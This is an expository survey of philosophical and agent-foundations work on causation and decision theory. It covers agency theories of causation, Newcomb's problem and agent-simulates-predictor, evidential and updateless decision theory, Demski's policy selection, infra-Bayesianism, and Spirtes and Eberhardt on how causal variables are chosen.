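Huw Price and Peter Menzies argued in 1993 that the concept of causation depends on our experience as agents who can intervene in the world, much as the concept of red depends on how things look to normal observers. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price argues that creatures in different circumstances from ours would apply causal concepts differently. In *The practical arrow*, he adds that physics alone doesn't explain why we can't affect the past, and that the explanation must also include our orientation in time as agents.

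One objection to the agency theory is that it can't account for causes that no agent controls, such as the Earth's revolution, which causes the seasons. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) also argues that the link with agency can't fully describe the conditions for using causal language. These objections matter less for decision theory, which is mostly about the effects of things agents can do.

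Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, apply the approach to Newcomb's problem. They favour the view that a causal link between A and B exists because it is rational to do A in order to get B, over the view that the link makes doing so rational. On the view they favour, CDT describes what causal beliefs are and can't settle a dispute about which act is rational.

Price and Liu's main example comes from Michael Dummett. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. They add a charge of tuppence for saying "Click!". Staying silent saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope, but the man has good evidence that paying is correlated with not getting bills.

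A causal decision theorist will say that the agent can't affect what is already in the envelope. Price and Liu ask what makes this true. If causes come before their effects by definition, the theorist needs to explain why rational people should act only for the sake of later events. If "A causes B" means that A is a rational way to get B, she must know whether paying is rational before she can say what it causes. Cartwright's distinction between effective and ineffective strategies doesn't help, because the two sides disagree about whether paying is an effective strategy.

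Price and Liu suggest comparing who does better over a long series of cases, as long as people can predict this without disputed causal claims. In the smoking gene case, people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it as often as smokers do, and they lose the pleasure of smoking. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up richer. A two-boxer will answer that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price and Liu reply that this counterfactual is as disputed as the causal claim.

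Price and Liu also compare two-boxers to someone who ignores a reliable crystal ball. Suppose the ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. David Lewis would say the chance of heads is still one half but you shouldn't be guided by it. Ned Hall would say the ball shows that the chance isn't one half. Both would bet on tails. Similarly, we could say that one-boxing causes the box to be full, or that CDT has exceptions. Price and Liu think this is only a choice of words and that one-boxing is rational either way.

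Price and Liu don't discuss ASP, but their test gives different results depending on which agents we compare. Agents that always one-box, whatever they compute, end up richer than agents that always two-box, so before the agent runs the simulation, one-boxing looks like a good way to get a full box. But among agents that have already computed that the box is empty, one-boxers would do worse than two-boxers.

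If causation depends on what is rational for an agent, the act is a cause of a full box before the simulation and stops being one afterwards, although the predictor and the boxes haven't changed. Price could accept this, because an agent that knows the contents is in a different position from one that doesn't. Someone who thinks causes are connections between physical events will see it as a reason to reject his theory. The test also fails if the predictor is always right, because no agent would then one-box after computing that the box was empty, and there would be no record of how such agents did. We would have to rely on a counterfactual, which the test was supposed to avoid.

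### Which questions the model has to answer

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a 1,000-ohm resistor in two circuits. One has a supply that keeps the voltage at 1 volt, and the other has a source that keeps the current at 1 milliamp. The voltage and current are the same in both until someone replaces the resistor:

| | 1-volt supply | 1-milliamp source |
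|---|---|---|
| With 1,000 ohms | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| With 2,000 ohms | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |
| An engineer's description | Voltage causes current | Current causes voltage |

Wentworth points out that the supply is part of the system, so this example contains two systems, and a realist can accept that each has its own correct arrows. He thinks the choice of model depends on us mainly because we choose which questions it should answer. Some sets of questions are more natural than others because we can answer them all with little information. For example, a few facts about each component are enough to predict voltages and currents. If we also wanted the masses of some components and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three, we would need unrelated information for each question.

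One reader objected that a constant-current source usually works by adjusting its voltage, so voltage causes current in both circuits. Wentworth replied that an abstract model can be right even if the physical details work differently. For example, turning the knob on a thermostat changes the temperature of a room, although the machinery contains a feedback loop. In every case he had seen where the abstract causal order differed from the physical one, the system included either feedback control or a model of itself. Newcomb's problem fits this pattern if the predictor uses a model of the agent, but Wentworth describes the idea as very speculative.

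James Woodward's *The problem of variable choice* (2016) also treats some variables as better than others for the purposes of causal reasoning. His criteria include the following:

- It should be clear what it means to intervene on a variable.
- Setting a variable to a value should have unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol does badly here, because its effect on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol changes.
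- It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values whatever the values of the others.
- The causal relationships between the variables should stay the same when background conditions change.

These criteria help with some of the earlier puzzles. Garrabrant's coarse and fine versions of an act can't appear in the same graph, because fixing the fine one also fixes the coarse one. Exact copies can't appear together for the same reason. In Newcomb's problem, the criteria count against using RIGHT (whether the prediction was right) as a variable. If the agent has taken both boxes and the opaque box is full, we could make the prediction right by emptying the box, which leaves her with $1,000, or by making her take only one box, which leaves her with $1,000,000. ACT and BOX don't have this problem. However, DECISION can also meet the criteria, so the criteria don't determine whether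 an agent should set her act or her decision.

Causal relations between variables can be independent of anyone's purpose even when the variables were chosen for a purpose. Jason DeWitt, drawing on Woodward, argues that human concerns help us identify causes but that the causal relation is independent of any agent's perspective.

### Picking a model to suit the act

Suppose that smoking causes cancer but a smoker would like a model on which it doesn't. The simplest way to get one would be to leave out variables, but Spohn's theorem shows that this can only add arrows between the remaining variables, not remove them, unless the probabilities happen to balance. The smoker could instead add a gene to the graph, but this would remove the arrow from smoking to cancer only if his evidence indicated that the gene explained the whole correlation.

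Adding an arrow is easier, since it only takes leaving out a common cause. A sailor who leaves out air pressure gets an arrow from the barometer to the storm, and he might hope to prevent storms by holding the needle still. Spohn can reply that we should treat every graph as part of a larger one we don't yet know, and that a larger frame would reveal air pressure as the common cause. This reply brings him closer to believing in one true model, though he doubts that a largest frame exists.

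On Price's view, causation depends on an agent's circumstances, not its preferences, so agents in the same position should agree about what causes what. The smoker's preferred model also fails the long-run test, because smokers who accept the model will get cancer as often as those who reject it. On Woodward's and Wentworth's accounts, our goals can determine which questions we ask while experiments determine the answers. For example, someone who insists that current causes voltage in the circuit with the 1-volt supply will expect 2 volts after doubling the resistance, but the voltmeter will still read 1 volt.

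These replies work because the smoker and the sailor are wrong about something they could observe. In Newcomb's problem, people can agree about every observation and still disagree about what to do. They can agree that pushing the agent's hand wouldn't change the contents of the box and that changing her decision before the prediction probably would. CDT then recommends two-boxing if she sets ACT and one-boxing if she sets DECISION. Spohn can say that the right graph depends on when she really decided, and Price can say that she should do what makes people richer in the long run. Woodward's criteria and Wentworth's natural questions leave both options open.

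### Using counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals

Chris Leong thinks that any attempt to justify a way of evaluating counterfactuals must be circular. In January 2022 he offered a $1,000 prize for the best post engaging with this idea. He rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and he concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. This leaves two possibilities:

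1. Counterfactuals are an unavoidable part of how we make sense of the world. We can then understand them only by using them and describing what we find.
2. They are a tool that we could have built differently. To justify our version, we imagine adopting other versions and ask how each would do in various circumstances. Both steps use counterfactuals.

Leong considers the objection that we might need counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals, but not to understand what they mean. He replies that we could follow the rules for manipulating symbols without a concept of counterfactuals, but we wouldn't understand what we were doing. Even describing a rule requires saying something like "if given this string of symbols, do that".

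Price faces a similar charge, because his theory explains causation in terms of agency, and bringing something about is already a causal notion. He and Menzies answered that people can learn what it is to bring something about from the experience of acting, before they have any causal concepts. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price prefers to explain how people came to use causal concepts rather than to define causation. The explanation can use causal language as long as the people it describes didn't need that language to start using causal concepts. This answer would also help Leong explain where counterfactuals came from, but it wouldn't tell us which ones to use in Newcomb's problem.

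A circular test can still give an unwelcome result. CDT's own counterfactuals imply that a two-boxing program is a bad one to have when a predictor is about to examine it, although they still favour two-boxing once the predictor has done so. Leong can't appeal to an independent standard to settle the matter, and in a later post, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he says we can evaluate ways of handling the circularity only from within some framework.

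The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what happens to them depends on real causes. Selection for agents that achieve certain results should therefore favour agents that reason causally. This selection doesn't require anyone to imagine alternatives, because the different organisms actually exist. However, it favours whatever works in the situations organisms meet. If they rarely met accurate predictors, selection would put little pressure on how they reasoned about Newcomb's problem.

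## Deciding without a causal model

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by the payoff the agent should expect given that it performs the act. This requires probabilities and payoffs but no causal model, so an agent using EDT doesn't have to ask which causal model is true.

### The same value for every set of states

EDT also doesn't need a privileged set of states. The short form of CDT, which uses P(s) for every act, recommended two-boxing when the states were "full" and "empty" and one-boxing when they were "right" and "wrong". EDT's formula, V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s), gives the same values for both pairs. The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The textbook chapter *Decision theory* explains that it improves on Savage's earlier theory because it still applies when the states depend probabilistically on the acts. It also gives the same values when the states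 don't settle the payoff. Suppose the states are the two methods the predictor uses: she scans the brains of half the players and gives the other half a questionnaire, regardless of what they will choose. Scans are always right and questionnaires are right 98% of the time, so she is still right 99% of the time overall, and EDT's values stay the same.

| States | V(one-box) | V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|
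| Full, empty | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Right, wrong | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Scan, questionnaire | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $980,000 = $990,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $21,000 = $11,000 |

In the last row, the payoff for each state is itself an average. For example, a two-boxer who fills in the questionnaire expects 0.98 × $1,000 + 0.02 × $1,001,000 = $21,000.

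The values agree because V(a) is a sum over worlds, with each world w weighted by P(w | a). If w belongs to state s, then P(w | a) = P(s | a) × P(w | a and s). So we can average within each state and then across states, and we get the same total however we group the worlds into states.

This applies only to states, so someone still has to specify which acts the agent is choosing between. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses by tossing a coin. "Take one box" then covers two acts with very different values, taking one box after a coin toss and taking one box without tossing a coin. The value EDT assigns to "take one box" therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks they are to toss a coin.

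### When the agent already knows the prediction

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein write that evidentialists one-box because doing so is strong evidence that they will get the million. In agent simulates predictor (ASP), one-boxing is no longer evidence of this once the agent has computed that the box is empty. An EDT agent then takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and gets $1,000. Using a different set of states for the decision problem doesn't change this.

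An EDT agent would pay to avoid this. Suppose it can delete its copy of the predictor's program without running it, and the predictor is 99% accurate about agents that do so. Deleting the program and one-boxing is worth $990,000, while running it is worth $1,000. EDT would pay up to $989,000 for the deletion, even after the predictor has filled the boxes. CDT would pay nothing at that point, because deleting a program can't change what is in a box. David Lewis objected to EDT on these grounds, saying it recommends managing the news.

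EDT has a further difficulty with agents that can work out their own choices. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, it gives one-boxing probability 0. P(full | one-box) is then 0/0 under the usual definition, so EDT can't assign a value to one-boxing.

### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT can't express some ordinary causal reasoning. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You don't need exact probabilities to reason as follows:

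1. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
2. Anything you do to it will make it less likely to work.
3. So you should leave it alone.

If we read the premises as claims about conditional probability, they can't both be true. The probability that the computer works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each thing you might do. If the probability is below this average for every kind of tinkering, it must be above average for leaving the computer alone. Suppose the computer works 90% of the time if you leave it alone and 50% if you tinker, and you think there is a 20% chance that you will tinker. The probability that it works is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Learning that you will leave it alone raises this to 90%, so premise 1 is false. Both premises can be true under CDT, because in a causal graph of the computer, tinkering is an intervention and leaving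 it alone is not.

An evidentialist can reply that EDT only requires people to base decisions on conditional probabilities and isn't meant to capture inferences. Here, comparing 90% with 50% leads to the right choice. Vassend answers that if EDT doesn't restrict how people justify their probabilities, nothing distinguishes it from CDT. He adds that people often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on inferences like this one, and that a complete theory should capture why an act is rational.

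But an evidentialist doesn't need precise probabilities either. They only need to judge that the computer is more likely to work if you leave it alone than if you tinker with it. This judgment leaves out the premise that doing nothing has no effect, but an evidentialist doesn't think the decision depends on that premise. So Vassend's case is most persuasive to people who already think a decision theory should express causal reasons. Even for them, his case requires only a causal fact about the computer, not a uniquely correct list of variables.

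Causal knowledge can also enter EDT through the choice of which variables to hold fixed. According to Vassend, sophisticated versions of EDT hold certain variables fixed to deal with the smoking lesion. In Ellery Eells's version, the agent feels a craving, or "tickle", from which she can already judge whether she is likely to have the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence about it. She doesn't need a causal model if she just conditions on everything she knows, including the craving, but she does if she has to look for the variables that confound smoking and cancer.

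### Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint

Updateless decision theory (UDT) uses conditional probabilities too, but evaluates options as if the agent hadn't yet learned what it now knows. The standard illustration is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid after tails. You learn that the coin landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

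Paying now gets you nothing, so both CDT and EDT refuse. UDT pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth $0.

A critic asked what was wrong with an agent that cares only about the selves it might still turn out to be. A defender of paying replied with an argument the critic had also just thought of. In a symmetrical version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always gain $9,900, while people who refuse always get nothing.

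Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out two versions of UDT that Wei Dai proposed. Write π for a policy, which assigns an act to each possible observation o. UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time:

π(o) = argmaxₐ E[u | my policy responds to o with a]

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π = argmaxₚ E[u | my policy is p]

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both use the probabilities the agent had before any observation. They can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, then tell it that this is its second turn and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If an agent using UDT 1.0 assigns probability q to the other press being red, it values red at 5q dollars and green at 10(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red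 if q is above two-thirds. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the policies and presses green both times.

Both formulas depend heavily on the original probabilities, though neither contains a causal graph. One reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

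In ASP, a policy is a way of responding to the computed prediction. Always one-boxing is the best policy unless an agent that does the opposite of the prediction could get the predictor to fill the box more than 99.9% of the time. So an agent that compares policies before it knows the prediction should choose to always one-box.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can go back to the probabilities it had before the coin toss. But in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), an agent that instantly draws every logical conclusion has no earlier probabilities, so it needs a way to be ignorant of mathematics.

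### Thinking briefly, then choosing how to think

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets this ignorance by stopping the agent's reasoning early. The agent uses a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm that served as the predictor in the long series of ASP problems. It works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. The prices are probabilities, and they improve as the market runs. An agent with time for n stages does the following:

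1. It runs the market for a much smaller number of stages, f(n). If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, an agent with time for a million stages pauses after about 14.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the state of the market after all n stages and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate its expected utility given that it adopts each policy, and adopts the best one. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, so that it learns what the others lead to.
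4. It runs the market for the remaining stages and does what the policy prescribes.

After so few stages, the market may not have prices for statements about the agent's exact problem. The agent therefore estimates how well each policy would do in problems of that kind, and later uses the chosen policy to respond to the details.

In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor also uses a logical inductor but runs it for only g(n) stages, fewer than n. The parties' axioms no longer matter separately from their computing power, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. Policy selection does well if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), so that

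f(n) < g(n) < n

At stage f(n), the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it can see that predictors tend to be right about the policies agents adopt, so it adopts a policy of one-boxing. With g(n) stages, the predictor can retrace this reasoning, so it fills the box. The agent later works out that the box is full and still takes only that box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance of one-boxing, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If it puts in money in proportion to the probability of one-boxing, the agent should always one-box.

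Some participants in the early discussions tried to rule out early commitment by requiring the agent to output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice, so that it couldn't settle on a complete output before running the simulation. Policy selection seems to handle this requirement, because the policy can be "take one box, and report whatever the simulation shows".

A defender of CDT can point out that the agent does all this reasoning after the predictor has filled the boxes. Adopting a one-boxing policy at stage f(n) doesn't put any money in the box, and it still costs the agent $1,000.

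### What the method solves

An agent using policy selection pays in counterfactual mugging even when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even, provided the fact is too hard to work out in f(n) stages. Policy selection also helps when an agent choosing between $5 and $10 wrongly believes that taking the $10 would be disastrous. Such an agent might never take the $10 and so never learn otherwise, but under policy selection it occasionally chooses at random, which corrects the belief.

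In XOR blackmail, policy selection does better than ordinary EDT. An honest predictor sends you a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has struck or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000. Once you have the letter, paying is proof that there was no disaster, so EDT recommends paying. But the disaster is equally likely under either policy. A policy of paying loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing loses $10,000, so policy selection recommends refusing.

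Demski also discusses an agent whose creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting makes the agent worse off, but not existing would be worse. An agent using policy selection plants the flowers if, at stage f(n), it hasn't worked out that it exists. If its starting information includes facts about itself, it knows from the beginning that it exists, and the method may fail.

Demski thinks that the method does fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put 5, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses because of one of its random choices. He sketches the following argument:

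1. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to 0.
2. It will then cross only when it chooses at random.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly those cases, so crossing does lead to 0.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0". By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing leads to 0.

The agent therefore refuses to cross, although deliberately crossing would be safe. A smaller f(n) only delays this, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments and suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90% of the initial money favors crossing. Demski expected such a trader to lose its money once the market proved that crossing was bad.

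### Why the stopping point is arbitrary

The agent's beliefs are too poor to choose a sensible policy if it stops too early, but if it stops too late, it already knows the prediction or the result of the coin toss. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in counterfactual muggings with easier mathematical coins, but the agent must then take less plausible possibilities seriously when choosing its policy.

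Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like these at the start and deciding at once how to respond. Demski answered that the market's first beliefs aren't good enough for recognising them. Richard Ngo suggested a further level, in which the agent reasons for f(f(n)) stages to decide how to use its reasoning at stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to an early stage, when the agent knows very little. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it should ignore.

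Another contributor describes choosing how much to forget as choosing which less informed agent to follow. On this description, an agent in ASP decides which earlier version of itself to obey, and its act can depend on that decision.

Demski applies this to counterfactuals. From outside a decision problem, we can swap in different agents and see how each one does, so the problem looks like a function from choices to payoffs. An agent inside the problem can only condition on its choice, but if it does so early enough in its reasoning, it gets something close to the function we see from outside. Each stage of reasoning gives a different function, and Demski thinks none is the correct one, though some have most of the properties we want. If he is right, an agent can act well without a uniquely correct account of what would follow from each choice.

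### Learning about the predictor

An agent could also learn to one-box from experience. Demski discussed this with Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, using repeated ASP, where one-boxing now can lead to full boxes later. If each choice determines whether the next box is full, one-boxing gives up $1,000 now for $1,000,000 next round, which is worthwhile unless the agent values a dollar next round at less than a tenth of a cent today.

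Kosoy thinks an agent that cares this little about the future should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski disagrees that the agent's values explain the loss. If both parties can think before the first round, even a slow predictor may get that round right by studying the agent's program, in which case a predictable one-boxer does better immediately. Kosoy replies that the agent would need some way to learn that first-round predictions are accurate. If it learned this by meeting many predictors, it would also learn that one-boxing goes with a full box. She adds that an agent with far more computing power could make the prediction wrong by doing the opposite. Demski agrees that it could, but says it has no reason to.

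Demski then suggested that the agent could decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. It could learn that this helps by practising on smaller problems during the first part of its thinking time. Kosoy described how a learning agent might do something similar. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it, which works only if the agent doesn't run programs that need more computation than the predictor has, such as a simulation of the predictor itself. The agent can learn that whenever it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box is full. This guarantees it $1,000,000 a round, the most it can get from a predictor it can't exploit. It could also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's state, but that knowledge alone guarantees only $1,000.

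Not every learning method leads to one-boxing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates from experience how much reward each act brings. They proved that such an agent can settle on a policy only if its acts under that policy are the best ones, given that it has that policy. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to the agent's general policy and doesn't foresee the agent's occasional experiments. If the policy is to one-box, the box is full, and an experiment with two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent can't settle on one-boxing, because whenever it experiments it finds that two-boxing pays more.

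In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of rationality for agents that can't work out every mathematical truth. They point out that assuming such omniscience leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. Their agent tests hypotheses about how to get high rewards. It must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised rewards arrive. If a predictor foresees each choice correctly, for example, the hypothesis "take both boxes and get $1,001,000" fails every test, while "take one box and get $1,000,000" passes, and the agent doesn't need to know why they fail or pass. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies players can settle into, for games between such agents.

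### Hypotheses that leave the predictor undescribed

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she said that it solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and at least a very large class of similar problems. She also said that updateless decision theory (UDT) had never been fully formalised before.

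An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it need not fix every probability exactly. For example, it can limit the probability of an event to between 0.3 and 0.45, or require every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence to be 0 without constraining the others. A Bayesian who considers only simple hypotheses is certain that the whole sequence is simple, which may be false. An infra-Bayesian can learn the pattern in the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

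Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesianism helps with predictors because an agent can't fully model something that is predicting it. With a full model, the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead rely on a partial hypothesis, such as that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem find a full box, and choose the policy with the best guaranteed payoff.

That explanation doesn't fit ASP directly, since the agent there can run the predictor's whole program. Kosoy's treatment of the repeated version relies on the agent learning to avoid resource-intensive computations. An agent that can state the right hypothesis may still not learn it. In her exchange with Demski, Kosoy said that counterfactual mugging is hard to discover from experience because the agent never sees what it would have received had the coin landed the other way.

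An infra-Bayesian agent that simply updates every distribution in its set when it learns something can reject a plan it made earlier. It can avoid this problem by fixing its whole policy in advance, as UDT does. Kosoy and Appel instead use more general mathematical objects that the agent can update consistently.

### Could the agent have had different code?

Soares and Fallenstein thought logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a program had a different output, were a promising research direction. Jessica Taylor thinks researchers should give up the idea. She imagines a robot that knows its source code is A and has just taken action X. The robot believes it could have taken action Y, but there is no possible world where A outputs Y. Taylor considers two ways to avoid this contradiction.

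The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and it can reason about what follows from each act it might take. Once it knows its choice, any statement of the form "if I take Y, then..." is trivially true because it doesn't take Y. A faster machine watching the robot may already know its choice while the robot is still undecided. Taylor thinks this makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

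Taylor came to prefer the other option, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have seen B when it inspected itself. That world is possible, but the robot's act now determines which code its programmers wrote earlier, so she has to give up the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it did before. She suggests combining this view with UDT and expects it to have much in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent you are as depending on your policy.

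In ASP, this would mean that if the agent one-boxed, the predictor would have examined different code and could have predicted one-boxing. This is close to the possible reading of FDT's suppositions that Kocurek favours.

Demski objects that the most likely world in which the agent has different code may differ from ours in other ways. Suppose an agent's code goes left, which has always earned it $10, and going right would earn it $5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine that its programmers wrote code that goes right despite this history. If going right pays $100 in one such world in ten and $5 in the others, it seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50, so the agent goes right and receives $5 instead of $10. Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are no less strange, because they suppose that a program known to maximise its payoff picks the worse option. She thinks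 it is more natural to suppose that the agent isn't a pure maximiser. She agrees that the theory is unfinished, but sees no logical contradiction that would prevent its completion.

### Does logical time restore a true order?

Policy selection doesn't use a causal graph, but it succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) only if the agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage of reasoning than the predictor reaches, and the predictor stops before the agent finishes. This order is in logical time and differs from the order in physical time, in which the predictor finishes before the agent begins.

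Demski also relies on logical time to suggest that agents can practise by thinking. He argues that every game is a repeated game in logical time, because an agent can work through many similar problems before it faces a real one. Kosoy objects to using this idea to justify algorithms that happen to use logic. She would first state what we want a learning agent to achieve and then look for algorithms that achieve it.

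Order also matters in *Understanding Trust*, where Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would want to change how it makes decisions. CDT can recommend such a change before a Newcomb predictor examines the agent. They prove that if only outward behaviour affects the payoff, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without the modification can produce the same behaviour and therefore the same payoff.

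They leave time and causality out of their formulas to stay close to the spirit of UDT. But in a footnote they acknowledge that some of both comes back through their assumptions that a self-modification can't change an act the agent has already taken, and that modifications can't undo one another in an endless loop. They put these rules into the description of each decision problem, but they aren't convinced that this is the best way to handle them.

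These orders fall short of a canonical causal model. The stages of a logical inductor order mathematical facts by when that inductor settles them, and an inductor with different traders could settle them in a different order. A realist can correctly reply that once we have specified both machines, how much each can compute before it stops is a plain fact. An agent in ASP needs to be roughly right about this fact, because it gets $1,000 if it chooses its policy too late. But the fact concerns two particular machines, and the agent uses it only to decide when to choose. The agent still compares policies using conditional probabilities, not causal arrows.

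The order can also depend on the agents' own choices. Demski expects games between policy-selecting agents to change dramatically if the agents stop at different stages. In the number-writing game, an agent that commits to 9 early enough for the other to foresee it gets $9 and leaves the other $1, so each player has a reason to commit first. If both commit to 9 without working out what the other will do, the numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything.

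## Whether two sets of variables can serve equally well

EDT gives the same values however we group the worlds into states, but a causal model may not. The positions first differ on whether two different sets of variables can work equally well. Someone who believes in one true model expects any other set to lose or distort something.

### Green and grue variables

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. We can define grue and bleen in terms of green and blue, and vice versa, so logic alone doesn't make either pair more basic.

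Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, asks whether anything picks out the correct variables for a causal model. He builds on an example from Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007). Two particles sit on a line at positions P and Q. Neither affects the other, and each stays where it is unless something moves it. Across many such pairs, P and Q are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Spirtes then defines two new variables, which we can call S and T:

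S = 2P + Q and T = P + 2Q

We can recover the positions from them, since P = (2S − T)/3 and Q = (2T − S)/3. Anything we can say with one pair of variables, we can therefore say with the other. But an intervention on a single variable in one pair changes both variables in the other:

| Action | P | Q | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P to 0 and leave Q alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
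| Set S to 1 and leave T alone | −2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

S and T have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. They have no hidden common cause either. P and Q don't cause S and T, which just redescribe the same positions at the same moment. The new pair therefore violates the causal Markov condition, which requires a causal explanation for every correlation.

A realist could use this condition as a test and say that P and Q pass it while S and T fail. Spirtes points out that when the variables follow bell curves and the equations are linear, infinitely many sets of variables pass. For example, P + Q and P − Q are also independent. With other distributions, the test can rule out some of these alternatives. If P and Q were the results of two fair dice, their sum and difference would not be independent, because a sum of 12 means the difference is 0.

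Redescription can also create loops. Suppose that A causes B, with B = 3A + b, where A and b are independent. If we define S = 2A + B and T = A + 2B and let the system settle down, Spirtes's translated equations become

S = T − s and T = (4S + t)/3

where s = 2A + b and t = A + 2b. Each of the new variables now depends on the other, although the original graph had a single arrow. This gives a realist another answer to Garrabrant's argument from agent simulates predictor (ASP). A loop may only mean that someone has chosen the wrong variables.

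Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a disturbance. He thinks the difficulty of telling the sets of variables apart is "quite general", but he doesn't know whether it also affects models with new disturbances at every time step.

### Can interventions tell the two sets apart?

P and Q look like the right variables because the particles are in different places, so someone can push one without touching the other. To set S without changing T, they would have to move both particles at once, by amounts that depend on both their positions. Spirtes says that no mechanism could do this reliably, because information would have to travel between the particles faster than light.

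He doesn't think this settles the matter in general. A causal model's prediction about an intervention still applies if the intervention happens by coincidence. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug often don't know which variable they are changing. And many variables, such as inflation and gross domestic product, don't occupy separate places.

Location does help in Newcomb's problem. The agent's hand and the opaque box are separate objects, while RIGHT (whether the prediction was right) has no location of its own. Location therefore favours ACT and BOX over ACT and RIGHT, as Woodward's criteria did. It doesn't settle whether an agent should set her act or her decision, since hands and brains both have locations.

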